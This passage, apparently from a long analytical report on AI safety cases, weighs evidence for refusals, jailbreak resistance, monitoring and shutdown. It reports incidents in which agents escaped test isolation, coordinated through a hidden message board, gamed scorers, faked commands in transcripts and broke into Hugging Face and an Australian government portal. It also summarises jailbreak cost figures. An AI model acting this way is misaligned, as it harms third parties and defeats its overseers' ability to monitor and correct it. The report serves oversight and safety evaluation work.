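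Conventional software can block a research model's internet connection, cap the number of copies, or cut the power, and engineers can check each of these safeguards thoroughly. But it cannot judge whether a conversation about chemistry is dangerous. That takes another AI system, whose reliability is about as hard to establish as the original model's. The safeguards engineers can trust most are therefore crude, and they protect better against a model that escapes than against one that gives harmful advice. They can still fail to prevent an escape, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

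Nuclear plants combine both kinds of protection. An ordinary control system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards an unsafe state, and a separate shutdown system stops it if both fail. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of costly emergency stops. Similarly, refusals and AI monitors could greatly reduce how often a developer needs its crude guard, even though nobody can say exactly how reliable they are.

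### Assurance 2.0

A developer that uses all of these methods has drill records, red-team reports, code reviews and a diagram of its guards, and must argue from them to a single conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter form of safety case, Assurance 2.0, for this purpose. Each step in the argument should be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The finished argument should also be "indefeasible", meaning that its reviewers can think of no new information that would change their minds.

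The method measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely that evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a safeguard fails on 10 per cent of demands. It would almost never pass 299 tests that the model didn't recognise as tests, so a clean record would be strong evidence against that failure rate. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance of a clean record rises to about 4 per cent. If it recognises and behaves well in all of them, the record will be clean whether or not the safeguard works, so it provides no evidence either way.

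Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from what they want to conclude. A developer might find that a command stopped every test copy in twelve drills, and want to conclude that it will stop every copy in an emergency. That conclusion needs a theory connecting the two. Engineers have a theory of how a steel shell's thickness affects its strength, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the theories that would connect an AI's test results to its behaviour in use are mostly missing. Their method cannot supply these theories, but it requires the developer to mark where the argument needs one.

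## Evidence that a model will refuse

A developer that says its model "refuses to help with biological weapons" may mean only that the model declined every request on a test list. The public needs a much stronger claim, that a determined person could not get enough help from the model to cause serious harm. Such a person can rephrase a request or try again from a new account, and may not need an answer to every request.

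*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2025, advises developers to start by turning their rules for users into requirements for the safeguards. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The paper also advises developers to state who they expect to attack the safeguards and what they assume about these attackers.

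A developer needs an argument about safeguards only if its model could seriously help someone cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. A developer making an inability safety case argues that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, while one making a control safety case argues that safeguards prevent misuse of a model that is. As models improve, developers can no longer make the first argument and have to rely on the second.

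### What each layer can do

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of layers of safeguards for a hosted model. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A second AI model acts as a filter, reading each request and blocking harmful ones. Another filter reads the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and identity checks make it harder for them to open new accounts.

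Testers can measure how often a trained model refuses requests with particular wordings, but that gives little assurance about other wordings. They can test a filter in the same way, and a developer can improve a filter without retraining the main model. But a filter often covers only one category of harm, such as biology. It can also fail on content that the main model can interpret but the filter cannot.

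A ban works differently from a refusal because it comes after the suspicious requests and mostly delays the attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring that delay separately. In the main exercise, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them keep working and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team could not try.

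The layers can also share information. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This makes repeated attempts harder for an attacker who keeps using the same account, provided the company flags the right people.

### Fixed tests, expert attacks and bounties

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better than the older model.

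It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps trying. If each attack has an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of twenty independent attacks will do so, though the filters might still block the answer. OpenAI also reruns attacks from earlier testing periods to check whether old weaknesses have come back, and runs new automated attacks to look for others.

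Expert attack exercises measure how much work it takes to find a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new method. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, and the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

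These figures support the claim that some developers have made attacks much harder. They don't show how long a novice would need, though the institute expects far longer. They also don't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the institute, gave about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that reports only its biology result is therefore reporting only its best result.

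In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. To do this, it built software that combines known attack techniques in many ways, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models.

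| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber; $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI notes that the two clean results do not mean those models are secure. It did not test every known attack, and its figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

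GPT-5.6 Sol did well against FAR.AI's attacks even though it refused only 59 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's own tests. The two results are probably compatible, because OpenAI's figure seems to measure the model's own refusals, whereas FAR.AI's attacks presumably also had to get past the filters. FAR.AI also counted only attacks that worked on at least three quarters of requests. An attack that works on half of them might still give someone all the help they need, so the absence of a universal jailbreak does not rule out harmful attacks.

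In a bounty programme, a developer pays outsiders who report a bypass. This brings in more people than a company could hire, and they can keep searching for as long as the model is in use. An unclaimed large prize is some evidence that bypasses are hard to find, but only if skilled people looked for one and would have reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, give reasons to doubt that they would report one. Probing a model for harmful output breaks the developer's usage rules, reporting channels differ between companies, and non-disclosure agreements can stop researchers from publishing what they find. The company judges the severity of a reported flaw in private and has an incentive to play it down. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he knows the system well but also has a professional interest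 in changing it. A developer could make its bounty more informative by publishing how many people took part, how many bypasses they found and how quickly staff fixed them.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

None of these results shows how much harm remains. Having to spend seven hours might deter a bored teenager but not someone who has planned an attack for a year. Clymer and colleagues try to address this with an argument that uses test results to estimate yearly harm.

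Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. FAR.AI's clean results cover searches costing up to about half that budget. To avoid underestimating the novice, the developer hires testers who are better than a novice at evading safeguards. It pays them bonuses for success and chooses people who own no shares in the company. They may attempt the requests in any order, search the internet and buy jailbreaks. Their results give a curve that relates the time a person spends evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests they get answered.

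The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The safeguards lower p(t) because attackers spend part of their time evading them. To find the harm that the model adds, the developer calculates R for the model with its safeguards and subtracts R for a world without the model.

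In an invented example, 20 novices make an attempt each year, of whom 18 give up after 30 days and 2 persist for 200. With an unprotected model, each of the 18 has a 1 per cent chance of success and each of the 2 has a 10 per cent chance, so the expected number of successes is 18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.10, or 0.38 a year. Without any model, only the 2 who persist have a chance, 0.1 per cent each, so the expected number is 0.002 a year.

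If safeguards make an attacker spend three days on evasion for each day of useful help, a persistent attacker gets only 50 days of help in 200 days, which might give a 2 per cent chance of success. Other attackers get about a week of help and have practically no chance. The expected number of successes falls to 0.04 a year, and the model adds 0.038 of these instead of 0.378. The safeguards remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but if each success killed 1,000 people, the model would still add 38 expected deaths a year.

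The developer needs a threshold to compare this figure with, but company frameworks generally lack one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

The conclusion depends mostly on the step from effort to harm. In the example, the testers measured only the three days of evasion. Experts would have to estimate how many people try, how long they persist, and how their chances improve with time. If 6 of the 20 novices persisted instead of 2, the added risk would triple without any change in the test results. In the published safety case, the evidence for this step is expert assessment. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none.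 That seems right, because a critic can at least dispute the number of persistent attackers.

The example also assumes that attackers must keep working to get past the safeguards. With a universal jailbreak, they might need to do so only once. Even if a novice needed ten times as long as the expert who took 7 hours, that would be about nine working days. Someone prepared to spend 200 days would have more than 190 left, and would keep nearly all of the 10 per cent chance of success. Safeguards that take experts hours to break therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker unless the developer fixes the vulnerability soon after the attacker finds it.

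### Whether rapid repair is enough

Developers who admit that they cannot prevent every jailbreak reply that speed of repair matters more than perfect resistance. There is a good argument for this when the harm takes months of work. If an attacker needs h days to find a jailbreak and it works for L days before the developer repairs it, the attacker has access for a fraction of the time equal to

L/(h + L)

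If an attacker needs ten days to find a new jailbreak (h = 10), they have access about 9 per cent of the time when the developer repairs each one within a day, and 75 per cent of the time when repairs take 30 days. To get the same benefit without faster repairs, the developer would have to make jailbreaks take about thirty times as long to find.

The formula assumes that each repair works and that the next jailbreak is as hard to find as the last. But an attacker may get past the repair by slightly changing the old jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing for this by making several variations of a successful jailbreak, giving them to different testers, and seeing how long each stays useful after the repair. The developer must also learn that the jailbreak exists, which is difficult if the attacker keeps it private and monitoring misses it.

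In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its defences every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. If the estimated risk still approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to use their new access, though this result would change with different settings from those in their example.

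The evidence that the developer would act within the month is weaker. The safety case cites the company's policy, which is a promise. As with the nuclear test, the claim needs evidence that the company can restrict access and that it will do so even when this is expensive. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release.

Rapid repair is not sufficient if a single answer is enough to cause the harm, because a repair stops later requests but cannot take back an answer that the attacker has already saved. Suppose twelve jailbreaks become public each year, the developer repairs each within a day, and someone with the intent and ability to cause the harm tries a working jailbreak once every ten days on average. The expected number of successes is 12 × 0.1, or 1.2 a year. If they occur at random, there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one,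 which no regulator would accept for a catastrophe. Speed still helps a great deal, since repairs that took a month would allow about 36 successes a year.

Clymer and colleagues leave harms that unfold this quickly as an open problem. For such harms, the developer needs safeguards that hold on the first attempt or a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or it can restrict that ability to users it has vetted. A developer that claims to repair jailbreaks within 24 hours should therefore also estimate how quickly someone could do damage with one.

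### How the evidence expires

New attacks make old test results obsolete even if the model does not change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, the hours that human experts needed in 2025 are no longer a reliable measure of the effort an attack takes. Attackers also share what they find, so a jailbreak that took an expert a day to develop may take the next person a minute to copy.

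Developers cannot assume that a more capable new model will resist attacks at least as well as the old one. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to attacks in data from a public attack competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance, and the effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter far more. A developer that releases a new model therefore needs new attack exercises as well as a rerun of the old prompts.

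Under the institute's principles, developers should plan these reassessments before release and consider the plan when deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. Such a plan works like the expiry condition of a safety case, and either a new model version or a published jailbreak should trigger a reassessment. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed fall far short of this. The median score was 21 per cent on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and the monitoring of whether they still work. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. The scores reflect what companies had written down, so actual practice may be better.

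### When the weights are public

Evidence that a model will refuse no longer holds once a developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then avoid the filters and bans as well as the refusals. The developer cannot fix downloaded copies or, as the University of Oxford (2025) noted, recall them. Test attacks on the developer's hosted version would reveal almost nothing about those copies.

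The developer could instead try to show that the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI, tested this approach. The researchers removed texts about topics related to biological threats from the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, whereas safeguards added after the main training had seldom lasted more than a few dozen.

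This supports a limited inability safety case. The models were small, and a determined group could train for longer or supply dangerous documents for the model to read. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that data filtering was also effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which work with biological molecules instead of text, but did not necessarily survive further training. Before publishing a model, a developer that relies on filtering should therefore test how much training it takes to restore the ability, because the model cannot be repaired afterwards.

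Open models also limit what the developer of a closed model can claim about its refusals. In mid-2026 the institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even perfect refusals would delay an attacker's access to a given ability by only a few months. The delay can still help if defenders use it, for instance to repair software that an attacker would have targeted.

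The result of the harm calculation depends on what the developer assumes attackers could use instead. If the comparison includes a rival's unprotected model, the new model adds little harm, and its developer can justify weak safeguards. The rival can justify weak safeguards the same way. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the safeguarded model with a world in which nobody has deployed an AI assistant.

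## Evidence that monitoring will catch harm in time

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, the developer has to notice the session and stop it. Monitoring matters even more when nobody asked for anything harmful, such as when a model breaks into a computer system while working on an ordinary task, because there was no harmful request to refuse. Developers often summarise their monitoring with a detection rate, the share of harmful events it flags, but a system with a high detection rate can still rarely prevent harm.

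### From the event to the response

Monitoring prevents harm only if the developer's systems record the event, a monitor flags it, someone reviews the flag and understands what it means, and someone with the authority to act does so before the damage occurs.

Suppose a monitor flags 95 per cent of harmful events, reviewers escalate 90 per cent of those, and staff act in time on 80 per cent of the escalated events. The developer then stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, of harmful events. It could truthfully report 95 per cent detection even though nearly a third of harmful events are not stopped. Raising detection to 99 per cent would increase the share stopped to only 71 per cent, while acting in time on 95 per cent of escalated events would increase it to 81 per cent. Money may therefore be better spent on timely response than on a better monitor.

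Multiplying the rates for each step works only if each rate is measured on events that the previous step passed on. A developer that measures escalation on obvious cases and applies the rate to subtle ones will overestimate the chance of catching harm, because an event that barely triggered the monitor will probably also puzzle the reviewer.

As with a time limit on shutdown, whether staff act "in time" depends on how fast the harm develops. If a monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alert, staff take 30 to assess it and the shutdown takes 20, the whole response takes an hour. The developer can then prevent harm that takes a day to develop, but not harm that takes half an hour.

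### Ten thousand alarms for ten real cases

Harmful sessions with a popular model are rare, so even an accurate monitor is hard to use. Suppose 10 of 10 million sessions are harmful. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of harmful sessions would catch 9 or 10 of them. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

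At ten minutes per alarm, the reviews would take nearly 1,700 hours. If all 10 million sessions took place in one day, the developer would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A reviewer who has dismissed 999 alarms is also likely to dismiss the next one quickly, so a high false-alarm rate lowers the escalation rate.

Developers can use a second, slower monitor to check the cases the first one flags. If the second monitor forwards 95 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false ones, reviewers receive about 9 real cases and 100 false alarms, which they can review in 18 hours. The gain is smaller if both monitors make the same mistakes, such as taking legitimate security research for an attack.

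False alarms also affect how well cautious defaults work. OpenAI, for example, has a rule that staff pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. If staff could not dismiss 5 per cent of 10,000 such alerts in time, the rule would require 500 pauses, and the company would soon be tempted to relax it. Anyone assessing such a rule needs to know how many alerts it covers and how many of them are false.

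Misbehaviour is much more common during training, and the difficulty is telling which cases are serious. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that most of the cheating the company sees consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A correct alert for cheating may therefore not justify stopping anything. Reviewers have to recognise the occasional case where the model is breaking into something to get the answer.

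### What developers offer as evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists human oversight among the safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. People must be able to oversee the model's actions and correct harmful ones with an acceptable delay, so that severe harm does not occur. For misuse by customers, monitors must stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Both tests are sensible because they cover the response as well as the alert. However, an outsider cannot tell whether a system passes them without knowing what delay the company considers acceptable.

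Stelling and colleagues' independent scoring of these frameworks gives little reason for confidence. No company scored above 34 per cent overall, and the median was 18 per cent. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified kinds of risk. This is a serious gap for monitoring because somebody has to decide what a monitor should look for. On loss of control, companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks gave no assurance that anyone outside the monitoring team would check its work.

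A developer could provide better evidence by testing the whole chain at once. It could insert fake harmful sessions into the live system without warning the reviewers, and time how long they take to stop each one. If they stopped all 29 sessions in time, the result would exclude failure rates above 10 per cent for events of that kind. It would be much weaker evidence about events unlike the planted ones, and so far the most serious incidents have involved behaviour that the developer did not expect.

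### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, so they could use tools and carry out many steps on their own. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the other agents. But all of them could download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, and they used it to post messages to one another.

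METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

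The dates and times below come from OpenAI's report, and times are in UTC. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of what staff knew is the company's own.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another in Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
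| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it became unavailable | Responders found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service with fixes and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response until 19 July |
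| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, took credentials and downloaded private code | No response until 19 July |
| 19 July | Took control of machines in OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03; staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | Staff connected the activity with the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

More than eight days passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets, early on 11 July, and the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), which would make the gap longer. The alert concerned OpenAI's systems, and staff linked it to the attack on Hugging Face after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. On 17 July, before the alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face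 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI had enough time to prevent the attack. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained Hugging Face's secrets 76 hours later. Each failed action was another chance to notice them, and Fortune reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed.

The response on 19 July was much faster, but still too slow to prevent further damage. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If staff had met the company's new 30-minute limit, they would have paused the activity about two hours before the agents read those secrets.

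### The Medicare portal

An AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website in a single morning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

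OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which began after the attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

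The company sent its notice to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff read it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the original email. The Australian government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

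ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Some delay is reasonable, since a false report would waste the agency's time. But after four weeks of checking, OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Waiting therefore did not ensure the first notice was right, and an earlier, more tentative notice would have let the agency start its own investigation in August.

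OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the response had not been good enough. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the company promised a task force with independent Australian experts, focused on better notification. Better notification might help a victim limit the damage from a future breach, but it would not have stopped this one, which was probably over within an hour.

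### The September training run

The incident of 20 September went better in at least one respect. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites.

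Here the barrier failed, but OpenAI caught the breach and acted on it within days. The harm appears to have been slight. It is less reassuring that an agent reached the internet less than four weeks after OpenAI announced tighter network controls. The dates do not show how many minutes passed between the agent's question and the end of the run. That delay would matter a great deal if an agent sent out stolen passwords instead of a question.

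### Missing monitors, missed signals and slow responses

These incidents had different causes, one of which was gaps in what OpenAI monitored. The company had long used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used the models for coding, not in research workloads such as ExploitGym. The Medicare breach also went unnoticed until someone searched old records. Better monitors would not have helped if nobody had connected them to these workloads. To show that it has fixed this, a developer could check its list of monitored workloads against its computing bills, as it would check its inventory of model copies.

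At other times OpenAI received a signal and misjudged it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a tool raised an alert, and responders identified both the message board and the test that had caused it, but the run continued. On 5 July staff treated the problem as a flaw in Artifactory and repaired it, but the same kind of agents found another way in. According to OpenAI's report, incident response leaders did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. A developer could test for this weakness by giving old alerts to staff who don't know the outcome and recording how many would have stopped the run.

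Slow responses were a separate problem. On 19 July the alert was correct and staff took it seriously, but the agents acted faster than staff responded. Only timed drills can show whether OpenAI now responds faster. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company.

OpenAI's main evidence that its new monitoring works is its claim that the present system, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day would have been plenty of time for staff who responded within an hour. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack in detail, and a monitor will usually do well on the case its designers had in mind. The claim also doesn't show that staff would act on an alert, and in June they had two weeks' warning and let the run continue.

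OpenAI also tested its product safeguards, which it had left out of ExploitGym to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. When the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. These results are good evidence that customers were safer than the July attack might suggest, but they provide little assurance about research, where developers will sometimes have to switch such safeguards off.

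### Whether anyone can read the records

A reviewer can understand an event only if the record is accurate. The agents in July researched ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found the answer. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied contained faked commands, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no case in which an agent had successfully altered its logs afterwards, but could not rule this out.

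OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. That may be true of the methods tried in July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and METR received a copy made the next day. OpenAI's September guidelines address this weakness by calling for transcripts that nobody can alter.

The records were also too long for people to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), and its three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing. These agents missed data and invented differences between datasets, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. One described an agent's attempt to slip malicious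 code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that this was malicious.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they noticed no specific lie. An AI monitor can therefore read everything and flag the right event, but give the human reviewer a summary that makes the event sound harmless. A developer could measure this by having people review a sample of the original transcripts and comparing their judgements with those of staff who saw only the summaries.

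### Written reasoning

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have an advantage over those that see only its actions, because they may learn what the model intends before it acts. The July agents were open in their reasoning. One reacted to the message board by writing, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI found that the models were also highly explicit about attempts to deceive the automated graders. The company's claim that it could have caught the attack a day early therefore depends partly on the models having written down what they were doing.

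Monitoring a model's written reasoning may catch less harm in newer models. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's harmful actions leave no trace in its reasoning. A monitor that depends on the reasoning and catches 95 per cent of the rest would detect 76 per cent overall. With the escalation and response rates from the earlier example, the developer would then stop 55 per cent of harmful events instead of 68 per cent.

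A detection rate measured on one model is weak evidence about its successor, even if the monitor is the same. Developers could report two rates for each new model, one where the monitor has access to the model's reasoning and one where it has access only to the model's actions. The second rate would show how much protection would remain if the reasoning stopped being informative.

### Catches that nobody hears about

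A developer could fairly object that published incidents make monitoring look worse than it is. An attack by 700 agents makes the news, but a run that staff stop after a failed attempt to reach the internet usually does not. Two failures on two demands would normally rule out a success rate above about 78 per cent if they were a random sample, but the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach became public because monitoring had failed.

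The public record omits failures that monitoring missed as well as catches that companies didn't report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because an incident at another company led it to search its old records, and ITPro reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour the week before. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into real systems during tests, including some tests run by outside contractors. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether unreported catches outnumber undetected failures.

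Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions could miss rare harm. If reviewers read 2,995 of them and found nothing harmful, they could exclude a rate above 0.1 per cent, but that would still allow 10,000 harmful sessions in 10 million. A second, independent search of the same records would be more informative. If it found 50 harmful events and the live monitor had flagged 30 of them at the time, the monitor's estimated detection rate would be about 60 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because some events will have escaped both searches.

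OpenAI has already shown that it can search billions of old runs, so it could publish this comparison for the monitoring it has introduced since July. For each event that either search finds, it would need to report when the harm began, when the first alert came, when staff understood what was happening and when they stopped it. It should also publish the number of false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would never miss an event. If catches outnumber failures, the company has a strong incentive to release these figures, because they would show it.

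## Evidence that a system can be shut down

An accurate alert prevents harm only if the developer can then stop the model. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff had an accurate alert and the power to end the runs, but they took five and a half hours to start ending them. Evidence about shutdown therefore has to cover the people who use the shutdown command as well as the command itself.

### What has to go right

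The claim that a developer can shut down a hosted model within an hour has at least six parts:

- someone on duty has the authority to order the shutdown;
- that person decides in time;
- the command reaches every running copy;
- the model does not interfere;
- services that depend on the model survive without it;
- the model stays off.

The authority to order a shutdown is the easiest of these to document. A company can write down who has it and who takes over when that person can't be reached. But the document does not show that the deputy has read it, has a working password, or expects to keep her job if she orders a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary.

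Deciding to shut down in time is harder, because the evidence of danger will usually be incomplete, while the disruption from a shutdown is certain. A developer can make the decision easier by settling part of it in advance. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts does this for research, where a pause mostly inconveniences colleagues. Staff would find the same rule much harder to follow for a product with millions of users.

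Stopping every copy of a system is hard when there are many. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to stop on command because of a local fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all the copies stop is 0.999^2000, or about 14 per cent. Sending the command again to the copies still running mostly solves this problem. If the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the chance that any copy is still running after both is about 0.2 per cent. But repeating the command does not help with a copy that is missing from the developer's list, which is another reason to check the list against the computing bills.

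A model might interfere by blocking the command, starting new copies of itself, or persuading someone to wait.

A technically perfect shutdown can still do harm if it stops a hospital's booking system. Evidence that customers can manage without the model also makes it more credible that someone will switch it off.

Data centres often use software that automatically restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, which could undo a shutdown within minutes. A staff member who has not heard about the emergency could also restart the model. Programs that an AI agent has left on other people's computers may keep running after the model has stopped.

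### Fitting everything into an hour

Suppose shutting the model down takes four steps: reaching the person in charge, making the decision, sending the command, and confirming that every copy has stopped. If each step takes 15 minutes on average, the total averages an hour. The developer would miss a one-hour limit very often, because some steps would take much longer than usual.

A simple model of such delays is the exponential distribution, in which most waits are short and a few are very long. If each step takes m minutes on average and the steps are independent, the chance that all four together take longer than t minutes is

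e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/m

If each step takes an average of m = 15 minutes and the limit is t = 60 minutes, x is 4 and the chance of missing the limit is 43 per cent. To meet the limit 99 times in 100, the developer would need to reduce the average for each step to about 6 minutes, or 24 minutes for all four. Real steps are probably not independent, since a network failure could slow down all four, so even an average total of 24 minutes may be too slow.

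Drill reports should include how long each step took, not just whether the developer met the time limit. Four drills of about 20 minutes each are better evidence than four of 55 minutes, even if all eight meet the limit.

### A drill that tests each part

Many organisations rehearse emergencies with tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario. These exercises are cheap and can expose serious problems, such as two managers who each think the other makes the decision. But nobody sends the shutdown command, so the exercises don't test most of the claim that the system can be shut down.

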